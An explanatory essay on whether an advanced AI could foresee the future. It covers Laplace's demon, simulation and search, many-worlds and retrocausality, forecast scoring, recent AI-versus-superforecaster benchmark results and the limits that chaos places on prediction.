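# Could an advanced machine intelligence foresee the future, and what would that mean for human planning?

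## What it would mean for a machine to foresee the future

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence sometimes feature an agent that says it has iterated through the possible timelines and knows how things will turn out, and its listeners must decide what to do. This claim could mean four different things. The agent may have run simulations, searched through possible actions and the replies to them, looked into other branches of a physically branching world, or received information from the actual future. Computers already do the first two, but no known technology can do the last two.

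### Simulating and searching

The best-known picture of a perfect simulation comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that could also do the mathematics. It could use a single formula to calculate the past and future motions of everything from the largest bodies to the lightest atoms, and "nothing would be uncertain". This would work only if the present state and the laws of nature completely determined the future, and the intelligence knew that state and those laws exactly.

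Laplace took his evidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered this prediction verified. He thought a molecule of air moved just as regularly as a planet, and that only our ignorance made the two look different. But he also thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined.

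A practical simulation is a more limited version of this. It starts from an estimate of the present and applies rules for how one state leads to the next. Each complete run, called a rollout, produces one possible course of events. Running the model again with slightly different starting conditions or chance events produces a different course. After ten thousand runs, the share in which an event occurs is an estimate of its probability, provided the model is reasonably accurate.

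Several companies and projects now offer simulations of human affairs. MiroFish, an open-source program, turns news reports or policy drafts into a simulated society of AI agents. Its developers promise that users can "rehearse the future in a digital sandbox", according to the README reproduced on ecosyste.ms. Simile, a start-up that came out of Stanford, has raised $100 million to simulate how populations would respond to product launches and public policies, according to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026).

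In a simulated game, a rollout can be the actual future. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, uses the strategy game Freeciv. Forecasters read a report on a game in progress and answer questions about it, and then the game continues. Outside a game, nobody has the exact rules or the exact starting position, and small uncertainties compound. Laplace calculated that a story passed along twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, has a probability below one in eight of being true. The same arithmetic applies to a rollout of twenty steps if each step has an independent 90% chance of being right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A single rollout therefore gives an agent only a plausible story, and what it knows about the future comes from how often each outcome occurs across many rollouts.

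A chess program builds a tree of choices from its possible moves, each reply the opponent might make, and its own answers to those replies. It then recommends the move that does best against the replies that matter. Most lines in the tree will never be played, and the program can choose a good move without predicting which line the game will follow.

Outside chess, the hard part is predicting how others will reply. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. To find the probability of an outcome given your own orders, you take each combination of orders the others might write, multiply its probability by the probability of the outcome given everybody's orders, and add up the results. In the experiment,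 a language model predicted the board after each of up to ten candidate sets of orders, and the agent played the set with the best predicted result. When the model did not know the other players' orders, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but barely raised the actual gain. This suggests that considering more possible futures can make an agent more confident in its plan without improving the plan.

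### Other branches, and news from the future

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which originated with the physicist Hugh Everett, holds that when a measurement has two possible results, both occur, each in its own branch of the world. The branches then develop almost independently. An agent with access to other branches would have visited other timelines in a fairly literal sense. But quantum theory is linear, which means roughly that the branches add together without affecting one another, and physicists have commonly concluded from this that no message can pass between them.

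Some proposed extensions of the theory add a small nonlinear term, which would let a signal pass between branches. Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*. Random bits from a quantum processor determined whether their apparatus switched on a strong radio source or kept it off and checked for a signal. If branches can affect one another, the apparatus should detect a trace of the source when it is off in its own branch but running in the other. It detected nothing above the noise, which limits the nonlinear term to about one part in a trillion.

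*Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) describes a workaround that needs no new physics. An experimenter with total quantum control of a sealed laboratory splits the observer inside into two copies, one in each branch, and each copy thinks of a message and writes it down. The experimenter then runs the laboratory backwards so that everything except the writing returns to its earlier state, swaps the two copies, and runs the laboratory forwards again. Each copy now finds the other's message on the paper. Six quantum bits would be enough for a toy version. Doing this to a person would mean reversing everything that had happened in their brain and in the room around them.

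Even if someone managed to receive a message from another branch, it would come from a counterpart at the same stage of the same experiment, so the reader would learn what had happened in that branch but nothing about what comes next in this one. The phrase "knows the outcome" is also awkward, because if every possible result happens in some branch, surveying the branches would not reveal a single outcome to know.

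Receiving information from the future is different from predicting it, and general relativity does not obviously rule it out. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found an exact solution of Einstein's equations in which a traveller can loop back into their own past, but the solution describes a rotating universe and ours does not appear to be one. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent such loops from forming, and *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) still treats this as a conjecture. In *Retrocausal Capacity of a Quantum Channel*, Ji, Lloyd and Wilde (2025) calculated how much information a noisy loop could carry from a sender in the future to a receiver in the past, though they point out that standard quantum theory forbids such a loop.

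People have also looked for evidence of news from the future. For *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, Nemiroff and Wilson (2013) searched tweets and search queries for mentions of things before anyone could have known of them, and found none. In *Why the Future Isn't Trading*, Awad (2026) looks at prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader with news from the future would keep buying a winning contract until it cost $1, yet none of hundreds of thousands of contracts has had its final price from the start. This argument applies only to events that the price cannot influence, such as earthquakes, and only if there is a single timeline. It is further weakened because a loop in time leads only to places on the loop, and all the world's prediction markets sit on one planet within a few decades, so a loop could miss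 them all. Awad makes the same point about loops when dismissing Hawking's party for time travellers, for which Hawking sent the invitations afterwards and nobody came. Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, offers a model in which time travel is possible but suppresses itself, so that no visitors appear. The searches therefore do not prove that news from the future is impossible, but there is no known case of anyone having received it.

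### Forecasts and foreknowledge

A forecast is a statement about the future, usually with a probability, based on present evidence. By contrast, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future in which the future events themselves cause the belief. Gallow's knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter is not foreknowledge, because the belief comes from past winters and not from next winter's snow.

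An oracle is any source, human, machine or imaginary, that answers questions about the future. Gallow's is a special kind, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball, that reports future events much as a witness reports past ones. The event causes the report, even though the report comes first.

The difference between foreseeing and forecasting does not depend on how certain the speaker is. Laplace's intelligence has no doubts, but it still only forecasts, because it derives everything it believes from the present state of the world and the laws of nature. A meteorologist who predicts rain from falling air pressure does the same thing less accurately. In both cases, present conditions lead to the prediction and, separately, to the event. Simulation and search, the two methods available to computers, also produce only forecasts, however many futures they cover and however fast the machine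 is.

Gallow assumes that the future is as fixed as the past, and notes that if time branches or changes, it is less clear what foreknowledge of your own future would be. This is a problem for the agent that went through many timelines. If many timelines are real, the agent still has to say which of them its listeners will live through. If only one is real, the others it went through were simulated.

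### "Will" and "would"

Imagine a town on a rising river. An engineer who knows the council well puts the probability of a flood at about 10%. The council hears that the town will very likely stay dry, and decides to save the cost of a flood wall. But the engineer's figure took the wall for granted. Suppose a high crest and a low crest are equally likely:

| | Flood risk if the council builds | Flood risk if it does not |
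|---|---|---|
| High crest (50%) | 10% | 100% |
| Low crest (50%) | 0% | 20% |
| Overall | 5% | 60% |

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a flood at 5% if the town council builds a wall and 60% if it doesn't, and thinks the council is 90% likely to build. The overall chance of a flood is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. That answers whether the town will flood, but the council can't use it to decide whether to build the wall. If a flood costs $10 million and the wall $1 million, the expected cost is $1.5 million with the wall and $6 million without it. Calculating those figures requires the separate 5% and 60% estimates, which can't be recovered from the 10.5% alone.

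A planner needs to know what would happen under each available action. Gallow represents this in the formal theory of choice with a function for each act, called "would". The function takes a way the world might be and returns the probabilities of the results if you performed that act there. Each of the table's two columns is such a function for a very small world.

Inferring what an action would do directly from past records is often a mistake. Councils pile up sandbags when the river is already rising, so towns with sandbags may well flood more often than towns without. A stranger who sees sandbags is right to expect a flood. That is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another is observed. A causal forecast gives the result of bringing a condition about, and in this case it is that putting out sandbags lowers the risk of flooding.

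Machines make related mistakes. Diplomacy has exact rules, so Ni and colleagues could compute what would have followed from orders that no player ever gave. They picked cases in which changing the agent's orders left the next board unchanged. Two models that they had trained on game records, and that did not see the other players' orders, still predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases. With the other orders supplied, the figures fell to 33% and 29%. Some tests of AI forecasting avoid the problem. *FutureSim* (2026) replays news to AI agents that keep revising their probabilities, and it uses only events the agents cannot noticeably affect, because otherwise its builders would have to simulate worlds that never happened. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can predict what will happen, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what would happen if someone acted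 differently.

### Scoring a forecast

Laplace held that probability reflects partly our ignorance and partly our knowledge. If one of three urns is full of black balls and the other two are full of white, and you don't know which is which, the probability of drawing black from the third urn is one third. It rises to one half if you learn that the first urn is white, and to certainty if you learn that the second is white too, although the urns themselves haven't changed. AI forecasting companies likewise offer their customers probabilities rather than guaranteed results, The Straits Times reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the best systems already match the best superforecasters, people whose records put them near the top of large forecasting tournaments.

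A single probability is hard to call wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen. A series of them can be checked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
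| Rain tomorrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The train is late | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The bill passes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The mayor resigns | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The volcano erupts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.64, so the score is 0.128. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Suppose a bolder forecaster says that rain, a late train and the bill are certain and the other two impossible. This forecaster gets four out of five right but scores 0.2, worse than the cautious one, because it was wrong about the bill. An agent that says it knows the outcome is forecasting at 100%, so it receives the full penalty whenever it is wrong.

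A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Five forecasts are far too few to judge this. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, with rain occurring at those rates, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

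There is a reason for squaring the gap. If an event has probability *p* on the best use of the available information, and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is zero when the forecaster states *p* itself, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is the irreducible uncertainty, which no method could remove with the information available. For Laplace's intelligence, every *p* is 0 or 1, so this term is zero.

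A real machine works from partial measurements and is part of the world it is predicting. How small the second term can get for such a machine determines how much of the future it could foresee. Whether anyone could use its forecasts is a separate question, because people who hear a forecast may react in ways that make it false, and the event it predicts may be their own choice. The agent with the timelines has so far only made an announcement, and its listeners still have to work out what evidence would justify believing it.

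## How AI systems work through possible futures, and how accurate they are

### Running a model forward

Suppose the next five days of weather will decide whether a river town floods. In a very simple model, each day is wet with probability one half, and the river overflows if at least three days are wet. A program runs ten thousand rollouts of this model. In each one, it draws each day's weather at random and raises the river after every wet day. It then counts the rollouts that ended in a flood.

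If the town can affect the river, the program has to simulate the town's different choices as well as chance events. It can simulate ten thousand weeks with the sluice gates open from the first day and ten thousand with them shut, then compare the number of floods. The town might also prefer to open the gates only if the first two days are wet, so the program needs to test rules for when to open them as well as fixed choices.

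This model is small enough to check by hand. Five days give 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of weather, and 16 of them have three or more wet days, so the chance of a flood is exactly 50%. About half of the ten thousand rollouts will end in a flood. The rollouts give a distribution over outcomes, but they don't show which of the 32 sequences the actual week will follow, so even an agent that had simulated all 32 could only put the chance of a flood at 50%.

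The count has some sampling error. With *n* independent rollouts and a probability *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for 10,000 rollouts and a probability of 50% comes to half a percentage point. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Rare events are harder to catch. If something has a one-in-a-million chance in each run, there is a 99% chance that it never happens in ten thousand runs, and the program will report its probability as zero.

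More runs reduce the random scatter in the estimate but don't correct errors in the model. If the true chance of a wet day is 60%, the true chance of a flood is about 68%, but the program's estimate will stay near 50% even after a million runs. An error in the starting river level also makes the estimate wrong. If the river is higher than the level used in the program, so that two wet days are enough to cause a flood, the chance of a flood is 81% even with the original chance of rain. A careful modeller varies the starting level and the chance of rain between runs so that the result reflects uncertainty about them, but this doesn't account for mistakes the modeller hasn't thought of.

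### Why search has to prune

Real decisions involve more possibilities than whether a week will be wet or dry. Ten options at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

The standard error of an estimated probability depends on the number of rollouts, not the number of branches, so ten thousand random draws from 10²⁰ sequences are as informative as ten thousand draws from 32. Choosing a plan is harder, because the best plan may lie on a branch that random draws never reach.

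A program that searches for plans has to prune, or drop whole branches without exploring them. Some pruning doesn't change the result. Once a chess program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to look at the other replies. With ten options at each of twenty steps, this reduces 10²⁰ sequences to about 2 × 10¹⁰ in the best case and still finds the same move as the full search. Most planning problems don't offer such guarantees, so the program has to estimate which branches to drop. It might keep the ten most promising partial plans at each step, extend each of them in ten ways, and drop the rest. Twenty steps then take about 1,900 evaluations. But the program may drop a plan at the first step if its drawbacks come early and its benefits come late, such as moving people out of low-lying streets before any rain has fallen.

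Even so, machines can consider many more branches than people can. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting closely, points out that it would be crazy to ask people for a forecast on each combination, while for an AI it might just mean a somewhat higher bill. But for any problem with a realistic number of steps, an agent can examine only some of the possible futures, even if it reports having examined them all, and the reliability of that report depends on the rule used to select them.

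### How language-model forecasters work

The AI systems that compete with the best human forecasters are language models with search tools. They research a question and reason their way to a probability, much as a person would. They mostly don't run simulations like those described above, because nobody has a set of rules that could simulate whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March.

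The simplest systems use a single prompt. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a set of plain bots to compare language models and has published their instructions. Each bot receives the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before giving its forecast as a percentage, it has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and two brief scenarios, one that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

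Start-ups add more steps around the model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how the system built by one start-up, Cassi, worked in January 2026. It first breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries. For the stock-market listing, these might be whether the company has hired banks and how long regulators usually take. It then searches the web and filters out irrelevant or outdated material. Several language models (o3 and GPT-5 in that version) make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a single probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system also compares its answer with the market price. Where the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the answer and can adjust it. This last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, about as much as models overall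 were then improving every eight months.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a similar system, explains what the parts are for. Searching in several rounds improves the evidence, averaging independent runs reduces random variation, and a supervising model looks into the remaining disagreements. A final statistical correction adjusts for the models' habitual biases. For example, if events that a model puts at 80% happen 70% of the time, the correction lowers its future 80% forecasts towards 70%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that combines five attempts of up to ten steps each, then also applies such a correction. Cassi leaves the correction out, having found that current models are already fairly well calibrated.

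It isn't clear how elaborate a forecasting pipeline needs to be. xAI had a preview of its Grok 4.20 model make eight forecasts for each question, using standard search and programming tools, and averaged them. In January, this method tied with Cassi's pipeline.

Averaging also has a limit, for the same reason that extra rollouts do. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

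σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Averaging eight forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 65% compared with a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it by less than 5%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from weaker models, cites research showing that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models do not necessarily make the best combination. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included Grok partly because its forecasts differed from those of the other models.

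These systems are also fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 it estimated the chance at 7%, citing 212 sources. Its reasoning was that halving the rate would require a treatment that worked against more than 200 viruses, approval in time, and enough people willing to use it against a mild illness. A rival system from the start-up Preseen put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. This shows that the machines can reproduce an expert's judgement cheaply, but nobody will know until 2040 whether that judgement is right.

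In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen describes this capacity for research as the machines' main advantage. Preseen's agent has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, and in half an hour it can do work that would take the forecaster a week. The forecaster argues that people often substitute judgement for analysis they have no time to do, so a machine's worse judgement may hurt its forecasts less than one would expect. The agents still can't open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident.

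### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Every two weeks, the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction platforms. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025. One dataset question was whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation would rise over the following year. A market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

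The AI systems and the superforecasters have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A calibrated forecaster who was 91% confident in every answer would score about 0.08. The institute fitted a straight line to the models' past scores and estimated that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

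*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that an AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time. Cassi's system led the AI field. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary table covering only those questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

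"Parity" here is a statistical judgement. The institute calculated how often a gap like the one observed would arise by luck if an AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before concluding that a difference is real. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because it can also result from too little data. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

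The comparison relies on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had been settled, and those 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score.

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also complained that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals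 than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

The company has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the objection about teams is a good one. The ForecastBench result concerns superforecasters working under July 2024 conditions, and it doesn't measure how an AI would do against a team that discusses and updates its forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results appear to have been published as of early December.

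Good Judgment also complained about models copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants in its main tournament the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and Bastani and colleagues found that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a reasonable way to get a good score, since prediction markets are quite accurate, but a score earned this way is weak evidence of the model's own ability to forecast.

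Dominus tried to measure what forecasters add to the market. ForecastBench's score for market questions already subtracts the market's own error, so a forecaster who does as well as the market scores zero. Of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, Cassi and the superforecasters' median appeared to beat the market, but Dominus estimated that luck alone would produce about two such results among so many forecasters.

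This does not prove that nobody can beat the market, for two reasons. First, other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus did the analysis, so it is fair to test those two on their own. Their p-values are then 0.004 and 0.017, which is decent evidence that both have a small edge. Second, the benchmark is stricter than Dominus's description suggests. Dominus describes it as the price that forecasters "were shown", but the scores are relative to the price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days more recent and more accurate. A forecaster who copied the price they were shown would therefore score slightly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than someone who copied that older price.

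That is still three quarters of the field. The institute also runs its own plain models on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus compared the results on the benchmark's 0–100 index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models can't search for news, so the comparison understates what a full system can do. But most of their apparent foresight on market questions came from the people and programs that had set the price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one noted that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

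*Not So Fast* also reports a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations mentioned relying on market trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with the September 2025 rate cut, which superforecasters had predicted with 100% confidence, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. But on a single correct forecast, being 100% instead of 90% sure improves the Brier score by only 0.01, so this example is weak evidence that superforecasters are more accurate.

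### People and machines on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval series avoids the two-year-old baseline by having ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus selects the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection. It then combines each team's forecasts and scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

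| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots grew until mid-2025 and then almost closed. The spring round had 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side remains possible. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

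*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the summer figures. The difference that season was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). People still did slightly better as individuals, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot, down from nine in the spring. It also matters which forecasts go into an average. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than a team of the ten best.

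In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the results up to 2025, but the two seasons of 2026 have made it out of date.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, with hundreds of entrants. They can update their forecasts, and those who are closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. In the spring of 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup, which ended on 5 September, and that this was the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from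 four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which is another reason to doubt that winning these contests depends on having an elaborate system.

A cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Its human entrants may not be the best in the world, and a season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. One of Preseen's bots finished in the top ten in spring but was 40th partway through the summer. Still, three AIs in the top five is roughly what one would expect if the best AIs and the best people were about equally good, as FutureEval also shows them to be.

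Neither group comes close to knowing how things will turn out, and even the ForecastBench scores somewhat overstate their skill. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means that traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain. How much more accurate forecasts could become depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

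### Long horizons

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away, because testing forecasts about events decades away would take decades. The cup's horizon is four months, and FutureEval's questions are similar. Even good forecasters are less accurate about more distant events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, but the superforecasters' accuracy still declined as the horizon grew.

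Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, told the newspaper that human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly. Developers can give an AI data that stops at a past date and ask it about events that have since happened, which also lets it practise on the same question as often as they like. But a language model may have learned the outcome during training, and *AIA Forecaster* warns that search results can reveal information from after the supposed date of the forecast. Testing long-range forecasts without these leaks would require an AI with no information about recent decades.

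Unusual events pose a similar problem, because there are few past cases to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The author, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that this question was unlike the questions on which the systems had proved accurate, and admitted that the conclusion was convenient. There is no track record on such questions to show whether the author or the systems were right.

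### Forecasting the progress of AI

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have a poor track record. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize since May 2000. By September, OpenAI had used an unreleased model to resolve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Willison (2026) noted on his weblog. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

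A 5% forecast for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1, but a single miss proves little. Forecasts about AI, however, have nearly all missed in the same direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that predictions made in mid-January about how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked too cautious by early March.

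The error may have come from a method that works well elsewhere. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it a little for present circumstances. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems in about 26 years, or roughly 4% a year. That is close to the 5% forecast, though the forecasters may have reached it another way. Using a base rate means assuming that the process producing the events stays much the same, and in this case it had changed. As with the wrong chance of rain, averaging more forecasters who use the same base rate doesn't help.

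Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten find the forecasters' long list of misses less puzzling. AI's abilities tend to advance together, so a forecaster who underestimates one will underestimate most of them, and the misses may all come from a single mistake. That is a good reason not to count each miss as separate evidence against the forecasters. But for people who rely on the forecasts, a single mistake that affects every forecast on a subject is worse than many independent ones, which would partly cancel out.

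Telling an AI to take a different view doesn't seem to fix this either. The experts told the blog's author that a forecasting system instructed to assume very fast AI progress just raises its estimates on all questions about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did in a survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster thought that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Many of the superforecasters added that the milestone would mean little because the test favours machines. The institute's straight-line projection, which pointed to November 2026, was closer to what happened, although by July AI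 had probably matched the superforecasters' score, not clearly beaten it.

Errors in forecasting AI progress can also make other forecasts less accurate. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, with the explanation that this would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". That forecast therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances by then, and the same is probably true of most forecasts about medicine, science or the economy that far ahead.

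## Limits set by chaos, chance and computing power

Forecasters who started from the wrong base rate for AI progress could have done better with a better model of it. Other errors would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can measure the present exactly and some events may have no measurable cause.

### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Two pinballs that leave the plunger at almost the same speed hit the first bumper at slightly different points and the second at quite different points, and after that they may never touch the same bumper again. The same laws govern both balls, and chance plays no part. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and most people know it as the butterfly effect. If a measurement of the starting state is off by δ₀, then after a time *t* the error has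 grown to roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The error multiplies by e, about 2.7, in every period of length 1/λ, which is the e-folding time. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and that happens at

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it surprisingly little. Measuring the present a million times more precisely adds ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 e-folding times. If errors double every day, that is about 20 days, and a second millionfold improvement adds only another 20.

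Chaos would not limit Laplace's intelligence, because the initial error in its knowledge, δ₀, is exactly zero. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that although exact knowledge of the present might give exact predictions, approximate knowledge, which is all anyone else has, gives approximate predictions only for a while.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some fluids can be forecast only so far ahead, however good the instruments, whereas the formula sets no such limit. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a tiny error become as different as two states picked at random, and the time this takes "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

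Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain why with a simple argument. Turbulent air contains swirls of every size, and small swirls turn over faster than large ones. An error in the smallest swirls spoils the next size up in about one turnover, then the size above that, and so on. Each time the size halves, the turnover time shrinks by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If the largest swirls take a time *T*₀, the whole climb takes

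*T* = *T*₀(1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) ≈ 2.7 *T*₀,

however small the swirls in which the error began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest swirls are 1,000 km across and turn over in five days. An error that starts in swirls about 60 km across then needs 12.2 days to reach the top. An error that starts in infinitely small swirls needs 13.5 days. Perfect measurement of everything smaller than 60 km would therefore add little more than a day.

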